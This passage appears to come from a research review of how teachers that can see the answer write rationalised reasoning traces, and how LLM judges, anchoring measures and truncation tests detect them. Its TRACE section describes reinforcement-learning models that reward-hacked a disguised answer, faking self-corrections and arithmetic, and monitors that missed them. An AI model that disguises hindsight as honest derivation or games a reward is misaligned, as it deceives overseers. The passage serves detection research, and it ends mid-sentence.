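A single trace written from a known answer is harmless if it matches an honest one, because training uses only the question and the text. A search for factors, for example, has the same effect on the student whether or not its writer had seen the answer. If traces written with and without the answer had identical distributions for every question, a student would learn equally well from either. Lee and colleagues' results with neutral instructions come close to this case. Their students did only slightly worse when the teacher could see the answer but the prompt did not ask it to reach that answer.

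The harm comes from changes in how often each kind of text appears. In the quadratic, 84 has six factor pairs, so a solver that tries them in random order will start with the right pair, 7 and 12, in one trace out of six. A teacher that is given the answer might start with that pair in half of its traces. Each of those traces could have come from an honest solver that guessed well, and a judge that flagged every trace starting with the right pair would also discard a sixth of the honest ones. But in 600 of the teacher's traces, the first attempt would succeed about 300 times instead of 100. A student trained on them could learn to rely on its first attempt and stop checking alternatives, although that attempt will succeed less often on new equations.

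Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests how much harm a shift of this kind can do. A single solution without a "wait" or a "perhaps" is not unusual, but a model trained on 800 responses with few such words lost more than half its accuracy on AIME 2024. Those responses were also far shorter than normal, so a judge could probably have picked out many of them individually. Lee and colleagues' traces with no early answer are a better example, since they lacked the most obvious cue and still carried a penalty of 8.6 points. The early-answer rule did not catch those traces, but nobody has shown that they were undetectable.

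A judge's failure to tell two kinds of trace apart is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally safe to train on. If the distance between the two kinds is at most δ for each trace and the traces are independent, two collections of n traces differ by at most nδ, and so do the expected scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of students trained on them. To guarantee a difference of less than one percentage point with 935 traces, δ would have to be below about 0.00001. A test on 1,870 traces is far too coarse to establish this, because it measures a judge's accuracy only to within about two percentage points. This is a worst-case calculation, and most small differences in wording will have no effect on a student.

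It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require judging each trace. In the example with 600 traces, a developer could restore the honest proportion of one in six by keeping all 300 that start with a wrong pair and a random 60 of the 300 that start with the right one. No judge could tell which of the traces that start with the right pair do so because the answer was known, but this doesn't matter for training. The developer would need to know the honest proportion first, and for most features of a trace the only way to learn it is to generate some answer-blind traces and count.

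## What biases a judge of reasoning?

Filtering traces with a judge can change how often each kind of text appears in the training data, and that change can harm the student model. If the judge's mistakes were random, the filter would discard some good traces and admit some bad ones, but these errors would be spread evenly across the data. A consistent bias, repeated over thousands of verdicts, fills the dataset with the kind of trace the judge favours.

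### Correct answers

The most serious bias for a hindsight filter is leniency towards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, because a correctness filter has usually removed the traces that reach a wrong one. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured this bias with 1,001 short solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution ended at the correct answer to the original problem but contained a planted flaw. The researchers deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed a premise from the question, or had Gemini 3 Flash write a circular argument. Judges graded each solution from 0 to 3 under a rubric that deducted marks for leaps and flawed logic.

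A grade of 3 for a flawed solution counted as a miss. Claude Fable 5 missed 16.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.1%, GPT-5 48.4% and OpenAI's older o1 74.8%. When the final answer was also wrong, none of the nine models tested missed more than 2.6%. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself, so difficulty with the mathematics does not explain the misses.

The shuffled solutions come closest to hindsight, because they use values before deriving them. One, about someone watching a 52-hour show, starts by adding 22 and 11 and only later works out where those numbers come from. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value, found that they all matched, and gave full marks, even though the fault was in the order, which it called "not ideal".

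The judges did best on circular arguments, but the wording may have made these easier to spot. Gemini had instructions to write them in pompous jargon, such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", which real hindsight traces lack. Even so, GPT-6 Astra gave one of the circular arguments a 3, crediting it with an equation that it didn't contain.

For three open-weight models, Sun and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to separate sound solutions from flawed ones. The table compares the share of flawed solutions each model rejected with the probe's accuracy (both in percent).

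| Planted flaw | gpt-oss-20b: verdict | gpt-oss-20b: probe | Qwen3-4B: verdict | Qwen3-4B: probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict | Qwen3-235B: probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Circular argument | 93.7 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 84.0 | 17.2 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing step | 41.1 | 56.9 | 13.7 | 65.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

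The researchers conclude that the models often detect shuffled or missing steps but accept the solutions anyway. This fits poorly with another of their results, that a probe trained on all the groups did little better than chance on the solutions that gpt-oss-20b had wrongly accepted. The claim that a judge detects flaws in solutions it accepts is therefore plausible for shuffled steps but weak for missing ones.

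There is better evidence that the final answer sways the verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a judge had accepted and added one to the final answer without changing the reasoning. Four open-weight models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. In a second version, the researchers left the text unchanged but overwrote the model's internal activity at the position of the answer with activity recorded from the wrong-answer version. This reversed between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts. Overwriting only one layer of the network reversed between 14.2% and 47.2%.

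But a wrong answer is itself an error, so a judge can reject the altered solution without noticing anything wrong with its reasoning. In one example, gpt-oss-20b accepted a circular argument about simplifying an expression, and after the alteration it objected only that a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the answer, but Sun and colleagues don't report testing whether a judge would read the steps more carefully if the answer were hidden.

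Sun and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, which told the judge to mark any solution with gaps or leaps as incorrect even if its final answer was right. All four open-weight models still did much worse on flawed solutions with correct answers than on those with wrong ones. Specialised step checkers also struggled. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to score individual steps, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, 67.8% of those with right answers, and only 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suspect that its training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the continuation reaches the correct answer. A strong model can fill in a gap as it continues, so the step after the gap gets a good label.

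A human check would help less than one might hope. When 195 people graded solutions to grade-school problems, they were 74.5% accurate on flawed solutions with right answers, not far below their 80.8% accuracy at solving such problems, but they were close to chance on missing steps. For now, the choice of judge makes the largest measured difference. If long traces behaved like these short solutions, a filter would keep about 48 of every hundred flawed traces with GPT-5 as the judge and 17 with Claude Fable 5. In C2-Faith, judges scored heavily cut solutions as nearly complete, which suggests that missing steps would remain the weak point.

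### Fluent reasoning

Reading a trace should help a judge decide whether the answer is right, because the trace contains evidence that the answer alone does not. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this by asking judges for a verdict on the same answers with and without the reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% correctly. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the published figures.

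| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers: answer only | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers: with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers: answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers: with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 85.7 | 22.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 30.5 | 28.6 | 17.2 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 63.1 |

The weak judge accepted almost any answer that came with reasoning. The strong judges used Qwen3-8B's reasoning to find its mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all of them. Tu and colleagues suggest that it looked plausible and well organised even when it was wrong. Developers choose strong models as teachers, so the last column is closer to their situation than the second.

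The same pattern was milder in mathematics. The test used 70 right and 70 wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to MATH-500 problems. As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 59 with it, while GPT-4o accepted one without it and six with it.

Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's traces to find out what the judges responded to. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the original traces, 39.2% when the sentences came at the end and 18.4% when they came at the start. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost nothing with the sentences in either position. Replacing all four sentences with false ones made Qwen3-8B stricter still, but GPT-4o slightly more lenient. Some judges seem to respond more to the interruption than to whether its content is true.

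This bias could lead a hindsight filter to favour the rationalised traces it should remove. A teacher that knows the answer doesn't need false starts, so its trace tends to read smoothly, while a genuine search is full of interruptions, often near the beginning. Irrelevant facts are not the same as abandoned attempts, so the size of the effect may differ. But *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier work in which language-model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Kim and colleagues found that removing such expressions from training traces was associated with large losses in accuracy, so a judge with this preference would discard some of the text that student models most need.

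Visible revision may have the opposite effect. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that judges may favour responses that show how they were revised, even if the revisions improved them only slightly. That would help the hindsight trace with invented doubts. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also lists a preference for longer responses among the biases of language-model judges. Tu and colleagues did not vary length separately from the presence of reasoning, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

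Their judges also had to reply with a single word, so they could not work through a trace before deciding. Letting them do so would probably be only a partial remedy, since Sun and colleagues' judges reasoned at a high effort setting and still excused missing steps.

### The judge's own rationalisation

Developers often ask a judge to explain its score, partly to check the verdict and partly in the hope that explaining will improve it. Both uses assume that the explanation reflects what produced the score. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether irrelevant labels could change a judge's verdicts and explanations while the texts stayed the same. They had five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge summaries of documents. In most experiments, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win.

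The researchers showed judges two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older extraction program, with the labels swapped. After a judge gave a verdict, the researchers revealed the true labels and asked again. The judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same.

The label also affected explanations for verdicts it did not change. In the two most susceptible models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the explanations for unchanged verdicts echoed the displayed label. In the other three models, at most about 10% did. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their formula gives 0.5 to two texts with no measured similarity, and two explanations for the same verdict are unlikely to differ more than that, so the figure probably measures something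 else.

These results show that a sensible explanation is poor evidence of a sound verdict. They don't prove that the stated reasons played no part in the verdicts, since a judge may have several real reasons and mention different ones each time. Zhou and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-8B's explanations were similarly poor evidence when it approved arithmetic that it had not redone. In Sun and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 noticed a missing subtraction but, reasoning from a known answer, argued that the student must have done it "internally".

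Tapwal and colleagues compared two remedies. The first tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The second, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It forbids the judge from editing those notes and derives the scores from them alone. They tested both remedies by padding one summary with redundant text and, separately, by rewriting it in a more confident tone.

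| Procedure | Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared (%) | Shift towards the padded summary (points) | Shift towards the confident summary (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct verdict | 76–85 | 4–11 | 4–11 |
| Criteria first | 76–82 | 9–14 | 8–14 |
| Quoted evidence first | 5–22 | 0–2 | 0–2 |

Naming criteria made the judges easier to sway with padding and a confident tone. The researchers think that criteria such as fluency let the judges justify rewarding assertiveness. A rubric for hindsight would not include fluency, but the result is a reason not to assume that any list of criteria makes a judge more objective. The criteria did help the judges recognise ties between equivalent summaries. Judges that gave a direct verdict almost never declared a tie, while those with criteria did so 71% to 84% of the time and those with locked evidence 82% to 94%.

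Locking the evidence is easy to adapt to judging hindsight rationalisation. A judge could first copy out the line where the answer appears and every earlier line that supports it, then score the trace from those quotations only. This might also limit the bias towards correct answers, because a judge cannot quote a step, such as a subtraction, that isn't in the trace. The evidence that locking works comes from small models comparing summaries, without confidence intervals, so a developer would need to test it on reasoning traces before relying on it.

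### Wording and the choice of grader

Equally careful graders can measure different things. Young's three classifiers differed by up to 12.9 percentage points overall in the share of traces they judged to acknowledge a hint, but the size and direction of the gap depended on the kind of hint. For hints about the model's own previous answer, the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement in 68.6% of traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 35.5%. For hints in a question's metadata, Sonnet found more, with 69.9% against 60.4%. It accepted vague phrases such as "the expected format" as references to the hint.

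Because the direction of the disagreement changes, no single threshold adjustment would make the graders agree. Suppose a developer wants to discard every trace that acknowledges a hint about a previous answer. Of Young's 650 traces with this kind of hint, the developer would discard 446 using the search and panel or 231 using Sonnet, but only 179 of the same traces would be discarded in both cases. Across all hints, the kappa between these two graders was 0.28, which indicates only fair agreement beyond chance.

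The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. The gap between the two judges ranged from 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points depending on which model had written the traces. The correlation between their rankings of the twelve models was 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. A developer choosing a teacher by its rate of suspicious traces could therefore choose a different one after changing the judge. Peng and colleagues' two judges agreed on the best of four methods, which suggests that large differences are more likely than small ones to hold when the judge changes.

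Young recommends publishing the full prompt, running at least two graders of different strictness and reporting the range between them. This stops a developer from mistaking one grader's standard for a fact about the traces, though the graders will still disagree. It is also cheap, since Sonnet graded all 10,276 traces for $48.99. If the graders are used to filter traces, the ones they disagree on are a good sample for a person to read.

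### Preference for related models

Teachers and judges often come from the same small group of strong models, and sometimes one model does both jobs. *Preference Leakage* (2025) counts a judge as related to the model that generated the training data if the two are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. The study found that judges favoured students trained on data from a related model. This bias affects both a filter and its evaluation. If a student learns its teacher's style and is then graded by a model related to the teacher, a high grade may reflect that style.

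A judge's preference for its own answers is difficult to measure because those answers may in fact be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. In this study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did, including judges whose answers seldom came first. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias.

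A preference for familiar wording could explain why anonymity helps so little. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to perplexity. A judge would then favour text that it can easily predict, including its own, without having to identify the author. Tu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, with their source clear from the context, and 61.7% when it judged its own answers and reasoning as an outside judge.

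Other studies find little or no preference for relatives. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores on the same answers to remove real differences in quality, then subtracted what the unrelated judges had in common. The remaining preferences for three families were 0.028, −0.035 and −0.008 standard deviations, none distinguishable from zero. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for leading models to be lenient with their own family. By contrast, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that also process images and found self-preference in every one, as well as a positive preference in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models.

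The findings may differ partly because the studies use different baselines. Suppose a model rates brief medical answers more highly than other models do. It will write brief answers and rank them higher than the others would, even if it has no bias towards its own work. A comparison with a panel of other models would count this as self-preference. For judging hindsight, though, the difference between favouritism and a shared standard hardly matters. A judge from the teacher's family may share the teacher's standard for which steps need explaining, and so find nothing missing.

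If a judge added half a point to every trace from its own model family, and one teacher from that family had written all the traces, the developer could correct for this favouritism by raising the threshold half a point. With traces from several teachers, the same favouritism would lead the developer to keep weak traces from the judge's family and discard better ones from other families. A shared standard is harder to correct in either case, because it raises the scores only of traces with particular gaps.

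The *LLMs-as-Judges* survey gives the usual advice, which is to use different models to generate and judge the traces. A further step is to use a panel of unrelated judges. *CAREBench* used a panel of three, which agreed better with human annotators when its members were weighted unequally (kappa 0.55) than equally (0.50). Rewriting the rubric looks less promising, because *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites evidence that self-preference persists even when the criteria are fully objective.

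*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes a second pass, in which the judge or a separate critic writes an analysis of possible bias and the judge then reconsiders its verdict. The prompt tells the judge to treat the analysis as a reference and to give no explanation for its final choice. A developer can therefore see that a verdict changed, but not whether it changed for a good reason. Tapwal and colleagues' judges also readily revised their verdicts when they received new but irrelevant information.

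The survey mentions another remedy for self-preference, giving the judge a reference answer so that the verdict doesn't rest only on the judge's taste. When the judge is assessing hindsight rationalisation, this may replace self-preference with another bias.

### Hindsight in the judge

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this hindsight bias from belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Sun and colleagues' judges showed something close to belief bias when they accepted bad arguments for correct answers. A judge also has to decide whether a solver without the answer would have had a reason to take the next step. Hindsight bias would affect that decision, because knowing the answer could make any step towards it seem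 natural.

Knowing the answer can help a judge spot an unexplained constant that matches it, as in the earlier physics example, but it could also make the constant look like a reasonable choice. Only an experiment can show whether giving the judge the answer raises or lowers the detection rate overall.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for hindsight bias that could serve as a template for testing judges. A language model predicts what a group of evaluators would say about a quantity whose true value they don't know. In one condition, the prompt also gives the model the true value. If its prediction then moves towards that value, the model shows hindsight bias, because the evaluators still don't know it.

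To adapt this to reasoning, a researcher could plant unexplained leaps in sound traces and cut each trace off before it reaches the answer. The judge would look for leaps once without the answer and once with it. If d₀ and d₁ are the detection rates in the two conditions, and f₀ and f₁ the false positive rates, the change in the judge's ability to separate leaps from sound steps is

(d₁ − f₁) − (d₀ − f₀).

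A negative result would mean seeing the answer makes the judge worse at the task. Counting false positives matters because a judge that only became more lenient would flag fewer sound steps as well as fewer leaps. Peng and colleagues ran one judging pass with the answer and one without, but each pass scored a different criterion, so comparing them cannot show what the answer changed.

The closest existing evidence is an example in Sun and colleagues' study, where DeepSeek-R1 judged a solution with a missing subtraction. The problem described a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The solution found that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then stated that the stops were 25 miles apart. DeepSeek-R1 noted that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, supplied the step 40 − 15 = 25 itself, and gave full marks. Hindsight bias in a judge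 would look like this, but the example doesn't isolate the cause, because the judge could see the answer in the solution and could also have worked it out alone.

Withholding the answer from a strong judge has limited effect, because the judge can often solve the problem itself. A judge too weak to solve it would be in a position more like the student's. But Tu and colleagues argue that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning behind it reliably, and in their experiments fluent reasoning misled the weaker judges most consistently. Revealing the trace to a strong judge in parts has the same limitation as withholding the answer, because the judge can often solve the problem without seeing what the teacher wrote next.

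## What do measurements without a judge show?

A strong judge cannot ignore an answer that it has worked out for itself. A program can avoid this problem by running a language model over the same trace twice, once with the answer in the prompt and once without, and comparing the results. These tests use token probabilities or forced answers instead of a judge's opinion, but a developer still has to decide what a high score means.

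### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues call a trace anchored if it depends on an answer that the writer could see. Their simplest measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive wording that appears in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · tf_A(w).

Both sums run over the words w in the answer, except function words such as "the" and words that also occur in the question. The counts tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) are how often w appears in the trace and in the answer, and the weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. Suppose the question asks why dough rises, and the answer is "Yeast releases carbon dioxide, which stretches the dough." With made-up weights of 5 for "yeast" and "dioxide", 4 for "carbon" and "stretches", and 2 for "releases", the total is 20. A trace that mentions yeast and carbon dioxide but doesn't use "releases" or "stretches"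 scores 14/20 = 0.7. Anyone who knows why dough rises would use those words, so a high score is weak evidence of hindsight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much more certain a model becomes about the next token when it can see the answer. At each position in the trace, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits if the model is certain and 3 bits if it considers eight tokens equally likely. The measure is the average drop in entropy over the T tokens of the trace:

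A_traj = (1/T) Σₜ [H(Q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − H(Q, A, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)].

In the quadratic example, a model that sees only the equation and the words "consider x =" might assign equal probability to eight numbers. With the answer in its prompt, it would assign 12 a probability of 1, so the drop is 3 bits. If the answer makes no difference at four other positions, the average drop across all five is 0.6 bits.

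In a trace of 1,000 tokens, the same drop would add only 0.003 to the average. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the drop at five positions (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through). Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by deleting a single line, about 1.4% of a trace, and measurements at five positions would usually miss a line that short.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which token the model expects. A model might be 97% sure that the trace will begin with "factor" when it sees only the equation, and 97% sure of "consider" when it also sees the answer. If the remaining probability is spread in the same way, the entropies are equal and the measured drop is zero, even though the answer has changed the expected first word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), would detect this change because it compares the two sets of probabilities token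 by token. Peng and colleagues report it as a supplementary measure.

Their last measure, probabilistic anchoring, is the fraction of the model's surprise at the answer that reading the trace removes:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

where ℓ is the average log₂ probability per token of the answer, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 move to the nearer end. If the model gives 12 a probability of 1/16 from the question alone and 1/2 after reading the trace, ℓ rises from −4 to −1 and the score is 3/4. A complete factor search would make 12 almost certain and score close to 1. For a problem with a short answer, the measure therefore penalises any trace that solves it. It makes more sense for the long, open-ended replies in this study, where sound reasoning about a question leaves most of the exact wording open.

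### When the teacher has to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues used these measures to test whether a teacher's reasoning depends less on the answer when the teacher is told to conceal it. They took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare models' replies, and had Qwen3-Max write a polished reply to each. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 then wrote traces leading to those replies. Most of the analysis used 5,000 traces per method. The neutral, suppression and skeleton prompts were those described earlier with the judge study.

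The table gives the scores on a common scale. For each measure, 0 is the average raw score of answer-blind traces, 50 is the median of the four methods' averages, and scores are capped at 100. Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Suppression with a threat of punishment | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
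| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The suppression prompt slightly reduced the overlap in wording but raised trajectory anchoring by 5 points. A trace can therefore look cleaner while the answer has more influence on how it continues, which is a problem for any judge that relies on hindsight cues.

The average drop in entropy was about 10% larger with suppression (0.347) than with the neutral prompt (0.315). KL divergence also rose, but by only 4%, from 0.961 to 0.998. It is reassuring that both measures rose, because KL divergence can detect changes that entropy misses.

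Answer-blind traces had an average drop of only 0.023, less than a tenth of the neutral figure. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of reference model, although the measure appears to separate the traces more cleanly than the judge study did. The reference replies came from Qwen3-Max, a larger model than the one that wrote the answer-blind traces, so those traces were often heading towards a different reply. Qwen3-Max's reply would then do little to help predict them, whether or not the other traces contained hindsight. A fairer baseline would use answer-blind traces that end at the reference answer. In mathematics, a correctness filter can easily select such traces, and the gap might be much smaller there.

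A second scoring model, Qwen3-8B, gave weaker support for the suppression result. Trajectory anchoring rose from 49.6 with the neutral prompt to 50.8 with suppression and 50.4 with the added threat. The lexical scores are identical to those in the first experiment, which suggests that Qwen3-8B scored the same traces rather than writing new ones. If so, the experiment shows that two related models score one set of texts roughly alike, but it doesn't test whether another teacher would respond to suppression in the same way.

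Peng and colleagues also counted the traces that scored below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, a region they label "Reason". Suppression reduced the share of traces in this region from 38.0% to 36.7% with Qwen3-4B as the scorer, but increased it from 37.6% to 38.9% with Qwen3-8B. The standard error of each difference is about one percentage point, so both changes could be noise. The label also gives these traces too much credit, because the teacher had the answer in its prompt for every one of them.

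After learning from suppressed traces, all four student models scored lower on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over several turns of conversation, and higher on ArenaHard. Qwen3-8B's MultiChallenge score fell from 38.2 with neutral traces to 35.5 with suppression and 33.0 with the threat, while its ArenaHard score rose from 50.8 to 51.5 and 52.8. It also improved on the other two tests of this kind. If greater trajectory anchoring makes a trace worse for training, students should do worse after learning from suppressed traces, so anchoring alone does not predict this mixture of gains and losses.

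Peng and colleagues borrow the idea of an ironic process from psychology to explain why suppression might backfire. A person who tries not to think of a white bear has to keep checking for the bear, which brings it to mind. A model told to conceal an answer might likewise have to keep track of what it must not write. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and suggest ways to test it, but leave the tests for later work. If the hypothesis is right, a suppressed model should direct more attention to the answer in its prompt, and changing its internal representation of the answer should have a larger effect on the trace.

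The wider gap between the two entropies may have a simpler explanation. If a trace alludes to the answer without naming it, a reader who cannot see the answer will find it harder to guess what comes next. This would widen the gap even if the teacher was not monitoring anything. Reporting the two entropies separately would show whether the trace had become less predictable without the answer or more predictable with it.

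### A measure that tracked length

An earlier version of the paper used entropic anchoring instead of trajectory anchoring. It measured how the scoring model's entropy changed from one step of a trace to the next. The score was high when entropy varied little overall but jumped between neighbouring steps, which the researchers took as a sign that the trace kept returning to a fixed answer. At first the results seemed to support their argument, with the score rising from 55.9 with the neutral prompt to 57.4 with suppression and 58.4 with the threat.

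The support weakened when the researchers repeated the analysis and subtracted the scores of answer-blind traces. The neutral prompt now scored 10.88, suppression 10.65 and suppression with the threat 11.53. The measure also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with trace length, on a scale from −1 to 1, after the researchers removed the average differences between methods. Length alone could therefore make a trace look anchored, while a short, smooth trace could still encode the answer without appearing anchored.

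Entropic anchoring's underlying fault was that it never compared the model's predictions with and without the answer. Trajectory anchoring makes that comparison, and its rank correlation with length is −0.07. It is the better measure, but Peng and colleagues adopted it after entropic anchoring had stopped supporting their claim about suppression. A test on new traces, with the measure fixed in advance, would be more persuasive than the existing results.

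### How early is the answer available?

Another approach is to stop a trace partway through and make the model answer immediately. A model that needs its reasoning should usually fail if stopped after a tenth of it, while one that is justifying an answer it already has should succeed from the start.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). The test cuts a trace at several points, adds markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, and records how often the forced answer earns the reward. For mathematics problems, they sampled five answers at each cut. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of success rate against the share of the trace kept. A high score means the model could answer early.

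TRACE was built to catch reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing the task. In one experiment, the researchers put the correct answer at the start of each mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's number, and trained models by reinforcement learning until the models exploited it. To label the responses, they replaced the disguised answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. Like Young's labels for hinted traces, these labels come from changing the prompt, not from anyone's reading of the text.

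One problem asked how many of the triangles formed by a cube's vertices are irregular. The model first reached a different number, appeared to correct itself, and ended at 24. When it was forced to answer early, it could already give 24. A judge that rewards changes of mind would have mistaken the apparent self-correction for honest work. In another response, the model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48. The product is 96, but the prompt had given 48 as the answer. A judge that checks arithmetic could catch this error.

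For comparison, Wang and colleagues had language-model monitors (Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for code) read the full traces and decide whether each solved its problem honestly. In a test on responses from a single model, which was given the answer in some prompts but not in others, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE stayed at about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. The mathematics monitor mostly relied on finding logical errors, so it had little evidence to use when the reasoning was sound.

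These monitors date from 2024, and a current judge would probably do better. Larger monitors detected more, although the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the one with 14 billion. Detection became harder as the models under test grew stronger and wrote more convincing traces.

Judges also seem to struggle most with the simplest hints. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the large monitor usually missed hints that gave the answer directly. When the hint was a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to work out the answer in its trace, and the monitor could catch that. Developers who generate answer-conditioned traces normally supply the answer directly, so their judges face the harder case.

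### What the forced answer can see

*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher that a developer openly gives the answer to, rather than a trained model that exploits a disguised answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, acted as a tutor and explained 1,000 GSM8K problems step by step, once from the question alone and once with a private answer key. The prompt told it to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem.

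The researchers cut each explanation at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and forced one answer at each cut. If pⱼ is 1 when the answer at cut fⱼ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

AUC = Σⱼ (fⱼ₊₁ − fⱼ)(pⱼ + pⱼ₊₁)/2.

An explanation that gives the right answer only at 75% and 100% scores 0.25 × ½ + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375. The maximum is 0.9 because the first cut comes at 10%.

In the usual version of the test, the model still has its original prompt when it gives the forced answer, so it can read the answer key. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the same explanations with the key removed from the prompt.

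| Explanation written from | Key visible to the forced answer | Right with no explanation (%) | Right at 10% (%) | Median AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question alone | No | 11.6 | 11.3 | 0.375 |
| Question and key | Yes | 99.8 | 99.7 | 0.900 |
| Question and key | No | 11.6 | 12.6 | 0.375 |

When the model could see the answer key, it was nearly always right before it wrote any of its explanation, because it could copy the key. The test therefore made almost every explanation look like a rationalisation. Once the key was hidden, the explanations written from it revealed the answer no earlier than the others. Among the 746 problems where both explanations reached the correct answer, the average difference in AUC was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.003).

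One problem asks how many 8-ounce bottles of sunscreen a woman needs if she uses an ounce an hour for four hours a day over eight days. The explanation written from the answer key ended at the correct answer, 4. When the model could see the key, it also answered 4 wherever the explanation was cut off. Without the key, it answered 4 only after reading the whole explanation, and the same was true for the explanation written from the question alone.

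The key still affected the model's reasoning. When the researchers supplied a key that was too high by one, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.3%, and the model, which has only 3 billion parameters, ended at the false key on 272 of the 1,000 problems. So a key can change where the reasoning ends without making the answer appear unusually early in the text. The instruction to write as if deriving the answer may have helped keep the key out of the model's opening lines. Lee and colleagues' teacher, asked to reach the answer, often stated it near the start. A test with the answer hidden would probably score many of those traces higher.

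A developer who wants to filter synthetic traces therefore gains little from the version with the answer visible, because it mainly shows that the prompt contained the answer, which the developer already has on record. The version with the answer hidden tests the text itself, as a student would see it. It also catches traces that make the answer obvious early without stating it, which the answer-first rate misses. In the original TRACE experiments, leaving the answer in the prompt was more informative, because models that had not learned to exploit it still needed most of their reasoning to answer correctly.

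### The student's probabilities

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, built a comparison between a teacher that can see the solution and a student that cannot into the teacher's own training. They gave a teacher both the question and the solution, had it write an explanation connecting them, and rewarded it according to how a student model read that explanation. If A is now the full solution, the reward is

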